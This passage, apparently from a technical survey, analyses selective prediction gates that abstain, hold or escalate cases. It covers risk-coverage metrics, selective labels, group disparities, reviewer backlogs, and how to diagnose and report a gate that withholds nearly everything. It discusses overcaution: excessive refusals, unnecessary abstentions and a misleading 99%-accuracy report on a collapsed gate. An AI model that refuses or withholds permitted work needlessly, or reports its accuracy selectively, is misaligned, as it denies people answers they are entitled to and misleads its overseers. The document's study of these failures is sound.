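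For the running example, this gives 4.2%. The five-point average of 5.8% is higher because it uses only the value at the end of each band. A perfect ranking of the same answers would score 1.3%, and a random one 8.1%.

In their tests of 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, one method had both higher accuracy and better ranking than another, yet the other got the better AURC. A few confident errors caused the reversal, many of them on pictures that were ambiguous or mislabelled. In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise AURC for giving extremely large weights to the most confident cases, whose order usually means little.

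The critique is persuasive when the confident errors come from bad labels. If the errors are real, an operator may want a measure that weights them heavily, because raising the threshold will not catch them. When several confidence scores are compared on one classifier's answers, accuracy is fixed, so the AUGRC ranks the scores in the same order as the AUROC does.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues show that the usual estimates of AURC are biased in finite samples, though they approach the true value as the sample grows. The estimate also depends on how researchers combine test sets. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) divided its data into five parts and calibrated the scores separately for each, so a score of 0.9 may not mean the same in each part. Pooling all five sets of predictions can therefore give an appreciably different AURC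 from averaging the five areas.

### Why the area can't detect a collapsed gate

Both areas measure the ranking across every possible threshold, so they don't depend on the threshold in use. With the badly scaled score from earlier, a gate with a threshold of 0.81 withholds all 1,000 cases. But that score keeps the bands in the same order, so the AURC is still 7.2% and the AUGRC is also unchanged. An engineer who monitored only these numbers couldn't tell a working gate from one that withholds every case.

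*Selective Surgical Action-Center Localization* (2026) found a milder version of this in software that marks where the action is in surgical images. The researchers set a threshold to accept 80% of the development images and kept it fixed. On images from new sources, coverage averaged close to 80% but varied widely between sources. An average over sources can therefore be close to the target even when the gate withholds far too much at some of them.

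Operators need measures taken at the threshold they use, starting with coverage and selective risk together. *Audit-First VAPO* (2026), which studies selective updates to a model under imperfect verification, requires a table of operating points and warns that an area under a curve must not replace it. One threshold in its tests had a risk of 2.3% and a coverage of 29%. A stricter one cut the risk to 1.1% and would have looked better if the tests had not required a minimum coverage, which it missed in every run.

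Coverage at a target risk is useful for comparing scores. The operator sets the threshold for each score by the same procedure and measures how many new cases the gate accepts. *ShiftGuard* (2026) did this for an image classifier that was wrong on 7.1% of 10,000 test images, using 1,000 other images to set the thresholds. With a target risk of 5%, a gate based on entropy, which measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability over the classes, accepted 84.8% of the test images. A gate based only on distance between learned features accepted 62.0%, withholding about 2,300 more images at the same target.

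The achieved risk shows how much of the withholding came from caution in setting the threshold. With a target of 5%, the entropy gate achieved 2.05%. With a target of 10%, it accepted 94.0% of the images, of which 4.45% were misclassified, so this looser threshold would also have met the 5% target. The 5% gate therefore withheld about 915 more images than its target required, and the classifier was right on roughly 670 of them. The 10% gate still withheld 6% of the images, although acting on every image would have met its target. The operator could not have been certain of this from 1,000 calibration images, but can find it out afterwards and reset the threshold with more data.

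*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) summarises such gaps as the target calibration error, the average absolute difference between target and achieved risk. This error is the same whether the achieved risk is 3 points above the target or 3 points below it, so the operator should keep the sign of the difference to detect over-abstention.

Total cost, which counts errors and withheld cases on one scale, is 2,160 for the gate on bands 1 to 3 and 3,800 for refusing everything. It can still mislead if every error carries the same penalty. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) give each of 15,000 questions its own penalty for error and prove that systems with the same accuracy can differ in utility. In their main setting, a right answer or an appropriate refusal earns 1 point and an unnecessary refusal loses 2. Half the questions call for a refusal,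 so a model that refuses all of them averages −0.5. Their summary measure is also an area, but in the main comparison it uses each model's own decision to answer or refuse as the score, so it can reflect excessive refusal. The error penalties are rough because language models assigned them by comparing questions in groups of four, and people checked a selection.

### Cases whose outcome nobody sees

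All these measures require true answers, and a working system often has them for only some of its cases. If the gate escalates a case, the reviewer's decision supplies a label. If the system acts, a label may arrive later, for example through a complaint, or not at all. If a hold expires or somebody drops the case, usually nobody finds out the right answer.

The problem of selective labels arises when an earlier decision determines which outcomes are observed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and others with formally stating it in machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long known it as verification bias, which occurs when only patients selected for a definitive test get a confirmed diagnosis.

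In the running example, 94.7% of the answers acted on are right. An operator with labels only for those cases might assume that the withheld answers were equally good and conclude that the gate withheld 379 right answers, when it actually withheld 270. An operator with labels only from reviewers can count the 270 right answers among the escalated cases but not the 32 wrong answers that were acted on.

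*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated bias in both directions. Estimates fell below the model's true performance when the labelled patients were the harder ones and rose above it when they were the easier ones. The paper recovered the true figures by weighting each labelled patient by how unlikely such a patient was to have a label. But a gate with a fixed threshold can leave some cases with no chance of a label, and weighting cannot correct for cases that are entirely missing from the labelled data. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) warns that standard corrections for a biased sample often fail on selective labels, even when the data include everything that influenced the earlier decision.

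The classifier's answers can be missing as well as the labels. In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) consider an outside evaluator who can't see what the classifier would have predicted when it abstained. They treat each abstention as missing data and ask how well the classifier would have scored without the option to abstain. The evaluator can estimate that score if every input has at least a small chance of an answer and the test data are independent of the training data. If the classifier always abstains on some kind of input, the score can't be estimated, because the hidden predictions there could be arbitrarily bad.

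In one simulation, two classifiers had selective accuracies of 86% and 81%, but would have scored 86% and 74% without abstaining. The method estimated this larger difference from the visible answers by combining a model of when each classifier abstains with a model of how good its answers are. Choe and colleagues suggest that auditors could require a vendor's classifier to have some minimum probability of answering each input, without making the vendor reveal the whole classifier. An operator who runs the classifier can record its forced answer on every withheld case, and then needs only the correct labels to score those answers.

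### How many cases to grade

Reviewers can supply those labels by checking a random sample of the withheld cases. This is safer than releasing the cases, because the system doesn't act on low-confidence answers. But some outcomes are known only after the system acts, such as whether a borrower repays a loan. The operator then has to release a small random share of the cases the gate would withhold, provided an error would do only limited harm.

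To estimate a share $p$ to within a margin $m$ with 95% confidence, the operator needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

graded cases. In the running example, 67.5% of the withheld answers are right, so estimating that share to within 5 percentage points takes about 340 cases. The operator also needs a sample of the cases acted on to complete the four-cell table. Estimating a selective risk of 5.3% to within 2 points takes about 485.

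At a review cost of 3 each, the 340 reviews cost 1,020. Random release is slower and can cost more. If the operator releases 2% of withheld cases, or 8 in every 1,000 cases overall, collecting 340 outcomes takes about 42,500 cases. Nearly a third of the released answers will be wrong, and those errors cost about 2,210. If the operator grades different kinds of case at different rates, each graded case must be weighted by the inverse of its chance of being graded, so a case with a 2% chance counts as 50 cases and one with a 1% chance counts as 100.

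A much smaller sample can reveal a serious fault if it is drawn from the withheld cases with the highest scores, which are the most likely to have been worth acting on. Suppose the gate has collapsed and withholds everything. Across all cases, 83.8% of the answers are right, and it would take hundreds of graded cases to distinguish that from the cost-based threshold of 81%. But if the operator grades 50 random cases from the top three bands, about 47 will be right. If the true share were only 81%, a result that good would occur less than 1% of the time.

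### Learning from abstentions alone

Many systems get reliable labels only when they abstain. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a smart speaker that can answer a request itself or send it to a larger model in the cloud. The cloud model's answer provides the correct label, but the speaker gets no feedback on requests it handles alone.

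Their algorithm starts with a finite list of $N$ candidate rules, each of which answers some cases and abstains on others. It discards any rule known to have made a mistake. If the remaining rules agree on a new case, it follows them. If they disagree, it abstains with a small probability $p$ to obtain a label, and otherwise gives one of the remaining rules' answers. The random abstentions eventually expose any rule that keeps making mistakes.

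Gangrade and colleagues compare the algorithm with the rule that, in hindsight, would have abstained least while making no mistakes. Over $T$ cases, the algorithm abstains about $pT$ more times than that rule, and the limit on its mistakes grows in proportion to $N/p$. A lower $p$ therefore means fewer unnecessary abstentions but more mistakes. When $p$ is set to balance the two, both grow roughly as the square root of $T$, so their share of all cases shrinks over time. The paper also proves that no algorithm can make one grow more slowly without making the other grow faster.

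The proof describes long-run growth and is little help in choosing a sample size. With 100 rules, a million cases and $p$ at 1%, the expected number of extra abstentions is at most 10,000, but the proven limit on mistakes at 95% confidence is about 750,000. The setting also assumes that every abstention produces a correct label, but the algorithm learns nothing from cases that nobody reviews. Where labels arrive only when the system acts, as in the loan example, the system must instead randomly release some cases that the gate would withhold.

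### Groups and rare classes

A gate can have an acceptable overall false-abstention rate and still withhold most of the correct answers for one group. Suppose the 1,000 cases in the running example come from two groups, and the gate acts on the same 600 cases.

| Group | Cases | Right answers | Coverage | Selective risk | False-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 800 | 690 | 66% | 4.2% | 27% |
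| Smaller | 200 | 148 | 36% | 13.9% | 58% |
| Both | 1,000 | 838 | 60% | 5.3% | 32% |

The smaller group gets fewer answers, and a larger share of them are wrong. Lowering the threshold for that group alone would give it more answers but would probably raise its error rate, so a better classifier or confidence score is likely to help more.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five image and text datasets where classifiers tend to rely on misleading clues. One task was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It can then miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

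Withholding the least confident answers raised average accuracy on all five datasets. On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in celebrity photographs, it lowered accuracy for the group whose accuracy was lowest to begin with. The classifier was often confident in its errors on that group, so a stricter threshold removed right answers faster than wrong ones. On MultiNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, every group improved. When coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group, but from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

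Jones and colleagues also compared each gate with a hypothetical one that let through the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chose them without regard to group. The real gates did substantially worse for the worst-performing group. Training the classifier to perform about equally well on every group before adding the gate greatly reduced the problem, and withholding then improved accuracy for every group. That training requires a record of each example's group, which developers don't always have.

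Small groups can also lose coverage because there are few examples of them. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that abstaining on low confidence penalises small subgroups for this reason. Its method decides such cases by consistency with the larger groups they belong to, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every fixed prediction.

On rare classes, a gate may withhold most cases because the classifier has few right answers to release. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested diagnostic systems on 2,000 patient records, grouped by how common each disease is. On ultra-rare diseases, eight small language models put the right diagnosis first at most 4.6% of the time, compared with around 40% for less rare ones. If a classifier is right on a share $p$ of cases and the gate acts on a share $c$, accuracy among the cases acted on cannot exceed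 $p/c$. To be right half the time when it acts, a gate on the best of those eight models could therefore act on at most 9.2% of ultra-rare cases, even with a perfect confidence score. It would have to withhold at least 90.8%, and no new threshold or recalibration could lower that share without missing the accuracy target.

The same study found a case where the choice of score did matter. Exomiser, a tool that ranks candidate genes from a patient's symptoms, was right on 13.3% of the ultra-rare cases. Its top score gave no usable gate, but the margin between its top two scores picked out a tenth of the cases, and Exomiser was right on 29.0% of those. The researchers prove that an operator cannot tell from unlabelled scores alone whether switching to the margin will help. To find out, the operator has to grade answers from the rare group itself, and a random sample of all withheld cases may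 contain very few from that group.

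## What happens to held and escalated cases in working systems

The costs in the running example assume that somebody reviews every escalated case and that every hold ends. In a working system, both depend on rules and staffing outside the gate. Even with the right threshold, people can go without an answer if nobody handles the withheld cases.

### How a hold ends

In Wang and colleagues' method for testing software agents, when a hold reaches its deadline, the system must deny the action, escalate it or mark it as unresolved. It cannot let the action go ahead just because time has passed.

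If the awaited event happens before the deadline, the system repeats every check instead of resuming the old decision. Suppose an agent holds a purchase until a supplier confirms a detail, and the customer withdraws permission in the meantime. When the confirmation arrives, the fresh check denies the purchase. A system that resumed the old decision would have bought the item without permission. The system also repeats its checks after an escalation is approved, because other conditions may have changed while the approver was deciding. It does the same if the agent acted on an outdated view of the situation, or if another action used up the budget first.

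The equivalent for a classifier is to rerun both the classifier and the gate on the completed record. In band 4 of the running example, the classifier has a 75% chance of being right. If the system holds a case until a laboratory result arrives, then releases the old answer without using the result, the chance of an error is still 25%. The expected cost is 6 (5 for the error and 1 for the wait), compared with 3.8 for escalating immediately.

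The harm from a missing deadline builds up more slowly. Suppose the 1,000 cases of the running example arrive every day. Under the cheapest policy found earlier, the gate escalates 300 of them and holds another 100, each for a result that has a 90% chance of arriving. About 10 of the held cases never get their result. Without a deadline, they stay open indefinitely, and after 30 days about 300 people are waiting for results that will never arrive. If holds expire at a deadline and go to reviewers, the reviewers get about 310 cases a day instead of 300. If the connection to the laboratory fails, all 100 holds expire, and the reviewers need enough time for 400 cases that day.

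An escalation needs a named decider for a similar reason. If the gate sends cases to a shared mailbox, each person who reads it can assume somebody else will decide. Wang and colleagues give only constructed examples, so they don't show how many cases would be forgotten without a named decider.

### When cases arrive faster than reviewers can decide them

Suppose the reviewers can decide 450 cases a day. On an ordinary day the gate escalates 400, which leaves room for 50 more. On the hard day described earlier, the cost rule escalates 700 cases, and the 250 left over take five ordinary days to clear.

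Now suppose a fault makes the gate withhold 940 cases a day. The backlog grows by 490 every day until somebody repairs the gate.

| Length of the fault | Backlog | Wait for a new case | Time to clear the backlog after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 490 | 1.1 days | 10 days |
| 2 days | 980 | 2.2 days | 20 days |
| 5 days | 2,450 | 5.4 days | 49 days |
| 10 days | 4,900 | 10.9 days | 98 days |

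Reviewers have so little spare time on ordinary days that clearing the backlog takes about ten times as long as the fault lasted. People can therefore still wait days for a decision after the gate is working normally again.

If each escalated case has a two-day deadline, reviewers start to miss it by the third day of the fault, and about 490 cases a day expire from then on. If the faulty gate withholds cases regardless of whether the classifier is right, the system either discards about 411 correct answers a day by refusing the expired cases or makes about 79 errors a day by acting on them.

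The operator can reduce the harm by sorting the queue. If the classifier's own confidence score still works, reviewers can take the 450 cases with the lowest scores and the system can act on the other 490. Those 490 contain about 23 errors, compared with 79 when reviewers take cases in order of arrival. Sorting won't help if the fault also affects the classifier's answers or its confidence score.

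A long queue also changes which cases are worth escalating. Suppose each day of waiting costs 0.5 per case. After a five-day fault, a new case waits 5.4 days, so escalating it costs about 6.5 instead of 3.8. The threshold for acting falls from 0.81 to about 0.67, so the gate should act on band 4 instead of escalating it. The gate then escalates only 200 cases a day, and the backlog shrinks by 250 a day instead of 50. When the backlog falls below 1,080 cases, band 4 is worth escalating again. With this adjustment, the queue clears in about 27 days instead of 49.

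### Reviewers under pressure

The cost of 3.8 also depends on the assumption that reviewers are right 96% of the time, however busy they are. Indirect evidence suggests that heavy use of automated advice wears people down. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) summarises a field study of radiologists who used AI tools. In two of the three departments, the radiologists found engaging with the recommendations so demanding that they left them out of their final judgements. Research on clinical software also links large numbers of recommendations to alert fatigue, in which staff accept far fewer of them.

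These findings concern people who receive advice from a machine. Reviewers of escalated cases have a different job, and the findings don't show how much accuracy these reviewers lose with each extra case. But even a moderate loss would affect which cases are worth escalating. At the running example's costs, escalation is worthwhile only if reviewers are right more than 90% of the time on band 4 cases and more than 75% of the time on band 5 cases.

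If a heavy workload lowers the reviewers' accuracy from 96% to 85%, they make 60 errors a day instead of 16 on the 400 cases in bands 4 and 5, and the total cost of the gate rises from 2,160 to 3,040. Escalating too many cases can therefore also make reviewers less accurate on the cases that needed review.

Withholding too much may also make reviewers less careful. The classifier is wrong in about a third of escalated cases when the gate works, but in only about a sixth when the gate withholds almost everything. Reviewers who can see that the classifier's answers are usually right may begin to approve them without checking. An operator can test for this by mixing cases with known answers into the queue and comparing reviewers' accuracy on quiet and busy days. Wang and colleagues suggest recording how long approvals and reviews take and how often people disagree, which would help show when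 the workload is becoming a problem.

### Missing evidence and unclear policy

Reviewers can't settle some escalated cases, so the time they spend on them is wasted. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) address this problem in content moderation, where a language model judges whether a post or video breaks a platform's rules. The researchers are from Zefr, a Los Angeles company, and two Israeli universities, the Technion and Reichman University.

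In one system, a language model can return yes, no, or one of two reasons for being unable to decide. It returns "inconclusive evidence" if, for example, a transcript is missing or a video frame is unclear, and the case goes to a senior reviewer. It returns "inconclusive definition" if the rules don't cover the case or differ between regions. That case should lead to a policy change or provide new training data, because an ordinary reviewer could only guess, while a new rule can settle every later case of the same kind. A missing transcript might also justify a hold if it is likely to arrive soon.

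A second, much simpler model then decides whether to escalate. It estimates how likely the language model is to be right, using that model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it gave either reason for not deciding. Bachar and colleagues compared this trained gate with thresholds on single scores. In one test, GPT-4o mini got 150 of about 900 judgements on English texts wrong. The best single score by cost was the margin between the two most probable outputs. The published F1 scores and numbers of escalations imply the other counts in the table.

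| | No gate | Margin gate | Trained gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases escalated | 0 | 331 | 148 |
| Errors caught | 0 | 117 | 105 |
| Right answers withheld | 0 | 214 | 43 |
| Selective risk | 16.7% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| False-abstention rate | 0% | 29% | 6% |
| Published cost | $127 | $132 | $38 |

Answers that passed the two gates had almost the same error rate, but the margin gate withheld about five times as many correct answers. It escalated so many cases that it cost more than having no gate.

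The trained gate saves much less than it appears to from the published costs. The cost formula adds the cost of an error for each one missed and subtracts the same amount for each one caught, so it counts the benefit of catching an error twice. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an error, which they estimated from the business a company would lose. If each error counts once and reviewers are always right, the total cost equals that of 150 errors with no gate, 245 with the margin gate and 140 with the trained gate. On that basis, the trained gate is about 7% cheaper than no gate, while the margin gate is 63% more expensive.

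With reviews this expensive, escalating a case is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 64% likely to be wrong. The answer was wrong in 71% of the cases the trained gate escalated, compared with 35% for the margin gate.

Results on a second dataset, 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, were mixed. For GPT-4o mini, the trained gate escalated 80 of about 300 test cases, compared with 107 for the margin gate, and cost less. For Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-32B, even the trained gate cost more than no gate by the paper's formula.

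Both tests were retrospective. The researchers chose how many errors each test set contained, and no moderators handled the escalated cases. Removing the two reasons for not deciding raised the cost for some models, which suggests these reasons help predict errors. The tests didn't measure whether using them sent cases to people who could resolve those cases.

### Referral in medical imaging

Most cervical screening slides are normal, and specialists' time is best spent on the few that may not be. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* tests whether software could classify the clear cases and refer the rest. It uses 917 existing images of single cells, split into five parts that each serve once as the test set.

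The study compared a single neural network with an ensemble of two. Their accuracy was similar, at 96.6% for the single network and 97.3% for the ensemble. But when each system's answers were ranked from most to least confident, the single network's first error came after 18.3% of the images and the ensemble's after 72.8%.

Suppose a laboratory acted only on the images before the first error. It would refer about 749 images with the single network (all 31 errors and 718 right answers) and about 249 with the ensemble (all 25 errors and 224 right answers). The false-abstention rate would be 81% for the single network and 25% for the ensemble.

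This comparison depends heavily on one confident error, which could be a mislabelled image. A laboratory also couldn't choose the cut-off this way in advance, because finding the first error requires knowing the true answers. The average selective risk over all levels of coverage is stronger evidence, and it was lower for the ensemble in all five rounds of testing.

When both systems had to classify every image, the ensemble made more of the most serious errors: it labelled 14 abnormal cells normal, compared with 10 for the single network. A cut-off strict enough to exclude all the ensemble's errors would refer all 14 to a specialist, but a more lenient one might not. Abnormal cells also made up 74% of the images but are a small minority in real screening, so the share of images referred in a clinic could be very different.

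A system that reads chest X-rays can abstain on one finding and still report another from the same image. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a *Scientific Reports* study of this approach. The system estimates the probability that each finding is present and abstains if that probability is too close to 50%. The study used three existing collections of X-rays from the United States and Spain.

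Yesil reports that balanced accuracy rose by 0.07 to 0.09 on four findings at 70% coverage. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on images with the finding and accuracy on images without it. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, has a summary of what appears to be the same study, with a wider range of 0.04 to 0.09.

If the system withholds 30% of its answers for each of the four findings, radiologists may have to open more than 30% of the X-rays. The share with at least one withheld answer is 30% if the same images are uncertain for all four findings, but $1-0.7^4$, or 76%, if the four uncertainties are independent. A radiologist who opens an X-ray to check one finding may well read the whole image, so the system could save much less work than its coverage suggests.

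Other work on medical images also doesn't study what happens once a case is referred. Hong (2026), in *DEGRE*, trained a small network to decide when to reject an ensemble's answer, using the ensemble's confidence and the disagreement among its members. Across twelve medical image datasets, this lowered the area under the risk-coverage curve by an average of 68.2% compared with an ordinary ensemble. This result doesn't show how many images a clinic would have to review or how long patients would wait. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* describes applications of abstention in medical imaging as "comparatively few".

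In the Thai clinics described earlier, researchers observed real use, including the extra work and travel that a test on stored images can't measure.

### How users react to an adviser that abstains

Withholding some answers can also change how people use the answers they do get. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with preregistered hypotheses. They recruited 600 people and analysed data from 455, excluding those who failed checks for attention, understanding or automated responses.

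Each participant made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. They chose an option, saw an AI adviser's response, and could then change their choice. For one group, the adviser made a recommendation every time. The other group read that the adviser would make a recommendation only when its input was likely to be useful. For two of the middle four decisions, it showed this group only "No advice available."

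The researchers chose those two decisions at random, and every recommendation in both groups was for a good option. The adviser that sometimes abstained therefore gave no better advice than the other. On the last two decisions, everyone received a recommendation, and the researchers measured how often participants switched to it.

| Participants | Adviser always advised | Adviser sometimes abstained |
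|---|---|---|
| Saw themselves as expert (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between the two kinds of participant. The fall among the others was not statistically significant on its own, so it may be due to chance. Participants' self-rated expertise predicted their reaction, but the accuracy of their first choices did not.

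Abstention seems mainly to have kept the self-described experts from losing interest in the advice. Among those whose first choice was wrong, acceptance of constant advice fell from 56.7% early in the session to 41.4% later. With the adviser that sometimes abstained, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, since people who trust their own judgement have to reconcile it with every recommendation. The self-described experts reported about 20% less effort when the adviser sometimes abstained, and the others reported no difference. But the researchers estimate that reduced effort accounted for only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose. They also measured effort after the decisions, so the order of cause and effect is uncertain.

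Another possible explanation is that the adviser contradicted the constant-advice group more often, because it recommended switching to the alternative good option in cases where the other group saw no advice. However, the researchers found no link between the number of disagreements and later acceptance among the self-described experts in the constant-advice group, which counts against this explanation.

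The adviser abstained on only two of eight decisions, so the results may not apply to a gate that withholds nearly everything. Its advice was also never wrong. If a real system gives some bad advice, making users more willing to accept its advice could increase their errors.

When a system abstains, people who depend on its advice have to decide alone. The message in the experiment gave no reason for the missing advice and no next step. A system that holds or escalates cases could tell the user who will decide and by when, but the experiment didn't test whether that would change the reaction.

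## Finding the cause of excessive refusals and reporting it

When a gate starts withholding far more than usual, the operator has to find out whether the classifier has got worse or the gate has a fault. Lowering the threshold helps with some faults, but if the classifier has got worse, a lower threshold lets more wrong answers through.

### The order of the checks

The operator should first confirm that coverage really fell. In the running example, coverage of 60% on 1,000 cases varies by about 3 percentage points either way by chance, so one day at 57% could easily be chance, but a day at 6% needs an explanation. Splitting the count by source shows whether the fall is general or comes from one clinic or supplier.

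The next step is to grade forced answers on a random sample of withheld cases. A sample of 200 gives the share of right answers to within about 5 points. The operator should combine this result with one from a sample of the cases acted on, weighting each result by its group's share of all cases, because accuracy among withheld cases changes with coverage. In the example, 67.5% of the withheld answers are right when the gate works normally. If the gate then withholds nearly everything and the classifier stays the same, that figure rises to about 83%, because the withheld cases now include the easy ones.

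If accuracy across all cases has fallen too, the refusals may be right. For example, if only 55% of answers are right, acting costs an average of 9 per case, compared with 3.8 for escalating. The operator should then look for the fault in the classifier or its inputs. Some of the most confident withheld answers may still be worth using, so those are the ones to grade next.

If accuracy has held up, the gate is at fault, and the operator can work through the causes in this order:

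| Possible cause | Symptom | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost ranking | Low-scoring answers are right as often as high-scoring ones | Calculate the AUROC and the share right in each score band | Replace or retrain the score |
| Changed scale | Scores have moved but kept their order | Run the old and new versions on the same stored cases | Set the threshold again |
| Missing inputs | Many cases have unusually low scores or none | Count empty fields and unreadable outputs among withheld cases | Restore the data, or score without the missing signal |
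| Small sample behind the threshold | Coverage fell when someone reset the threshold | Count the graded cases that the new threshold accepted | Grade more cases |
| Gates in series | Each gate holds few cases, but few cases pass them all | Run complete tasks and record which gate held each one | Remove duplicate checks, or set thresholds for whole tasks |

The operator first checks whether the score still ranks cases well, because resetting the threshold is the quickest remedy and works only if it does. While the graders are still labeling cases, the operator can count missing fields and holds at each gate, since neither count needs labels. Ten new gates in series, each independently passing 80% of cases, would lower coverage from 60% to about 6%.

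A score can get worse at ranking after deployment, so an old ranking test is not enough. Doku trained models to recognise film ratings that the main model would predict badly. Their AUROC was about 0.71 on the training data but only 0.61 to 0.62 on test data from three kinds of distribution shift. Some of that drop may be the ordinary difference between training and test data.

A language model that abstains in its own words may have no score to test. The operator can instead compare the old and new prompts, or the old and new models, on the same questions.

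### Two causes of the same fall in coverage

Suppose coverage in the running example drops from 60% to 6%, while the threshold stays at 0.81 and forced answers across all 1,000 cases are still 84% correct. The gate now acts on 60 cases and withholds 940.

One possible cause is an update that squeezed the scores without changing their order. Another is an update that replaced the confidence score with something unrelated to correctness, such as image sharpness. The distribution of scores could look the same in both cases:

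| Score band (200 cases each) | Average score before | Average score now | Share right if the scale changed | Share right if the ranking was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 99% | 84% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 95% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 90% | 84% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 75% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 60% | 84% |

A chart of the scores would show that they had fallen but not why. Grading the answers shows whether only the scale changed or the ranking was lost. Suppose the operator grades 40 cases from each band. If only the scale changed, about 24 answers in the bottom band will be right and the AUROC will be 0.79. If the ranking was lost, about 34 will be right and the AUROC will be 0.50. Grading 200 cases is enough to estimate the AUROC to within about 0.1.

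If the scale changed, moving the threshold to 0.62 restores 60% coverage and lowers the total cost from 3,584 to 2,160. If the ranking was lost, restoring 60% coverage lets through 97 errors and brings the total cost to 3,464. Acting on every case would bring it to only 3,240, so the operator would do better to switch the gate off until someone repairs the score.

Missing data would usually change the shape of the distribution. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cases lose one signal from the three-signal average described earlier. Those 900 cases can no longer reach the threshold, while the other 100 score as they did before. The gate still acts on 60% of the complete cases, which is 6% of the total.

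### The gap between a real gate and an ideal one

A repaired gate still makes errors, and the operator may want to know whether a better score would prevent them. The ideal gate that Rabanser and Papernot use for comparison, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one, has perfect accuracy at any coverage $c$ up to the classifier's accuracy $a$, and an accuracy of $a/c$ above that. The selective-classification gap $\Delta(c)$ is the ideal gate's accuracy minus the real gate's accuracy at the same coverage. They give an upper limit on it, made up of five terms:

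$$\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}.$$

- Bayes noise is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted cases, because the input doesn't fully determine the class. Cleaner or repeated labels help if the noise comes from labelling mistakes.
- Approximation error is how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one on those cases. A larger model can reduce it.
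- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases. Ensembles and scores that use the model's internal features can reduce it.
- Statistical error comes from measuring the gap on a limited sample. It shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of test cases.
- The last term covers practical faults, mainly incomplete training and distribution shift.

(The printed formula for approximation error does not match this description. It can be well above zero for the best possible classifier when that classifier answers "no".)

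In the running example, the gap at 60% coverage is 5.3 points. If the five bands already capture everything the input reveals about each answer, the whole gap is Bayes noise and no better score exists. If some unused feature could separate right from wrong answers within a band, part of the gap is ranking error. The counts in the bands are the same in both cases. To tell them apart, Rabanser and Papernot suggest training a second model to predict the classifier's mistakes. If it predicts them better than the confidence score does, a better ranking is possible.

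The terms can add up to more than the gap, so they are not shares of it. Suppose the bands capture everything knowable, but the score ranks cases no better than chance. At 60% coverage, the gap grows to 16.2 points, while the ranking error (10.9 points) and the Bayes noise among the accepted cases (16.2 points) add up to 27.1. An exact split for this example would count the noise only on the cases that a correct ranking would accept, which gives 5.3 points of noise and 10.9 of ranking error.

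Rabanser and Papernot varied the sources one at a time to test them. Simpler classifiers, noisier labels and more severe distribution shift all widened the gap. Of the scores they compared, ensembles of five networks narrowed it the most. They acknowledge that the sources interact, since a larger model often improves both the answers and the ranking. Their analysis treats all errors as equally serious.

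A gate can have a small gap and still withhold too many cases. After the change of scale described above, the gate acts on 60 cases with 99% accuracy, so its gap is only 1 point even though it withholds 94% of cases.

### One gate described in three ways

The way an operator reports accuracy can hide this kind of failure. The table compares the collapsed gate with the working gate and with no gate.

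| | Collapsed gate (6% coverage) | Working gate (60% coverage) | No gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on answered cases | 99.0% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Accuracy with abstentions counted as errors | 5.9% | 56.8% | 83.8% |
| Total cost | 3,584 | 2,160 | 3,240 |

Each measure ranks a different option first. A supplier who reported only accuracy on answered cases could truthfully describe the collapsed gate as 99% accurate. Counting abstentions as errors reveals the collapse but makes the working gate look worse than no gate. Only total cost ranks the working gate first, and it depends on cost estimates that readers may dispute.

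When averaging over thresholds, Traub and colleagues report the errors acted on as a share of all cases. This doesn't solve the problem either, because that share is lower for the collapsed gate (0.06%) than for the working one (3.2%).

### What medical studies disclose about inconclusive results

Medical tests often return inconclusive results, neither positive nor negative, and studies of their accuracy have often left these out. *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) combined 22 reviews that had checked 1,156 studies against STARD, a standard for reporting research on diagnostic tests. Only 35% of the studies had properly reported inconclusive results. The share ranged from 0% to 66% across reviews, perhaps partly because reviewers interpreted the standard differently.

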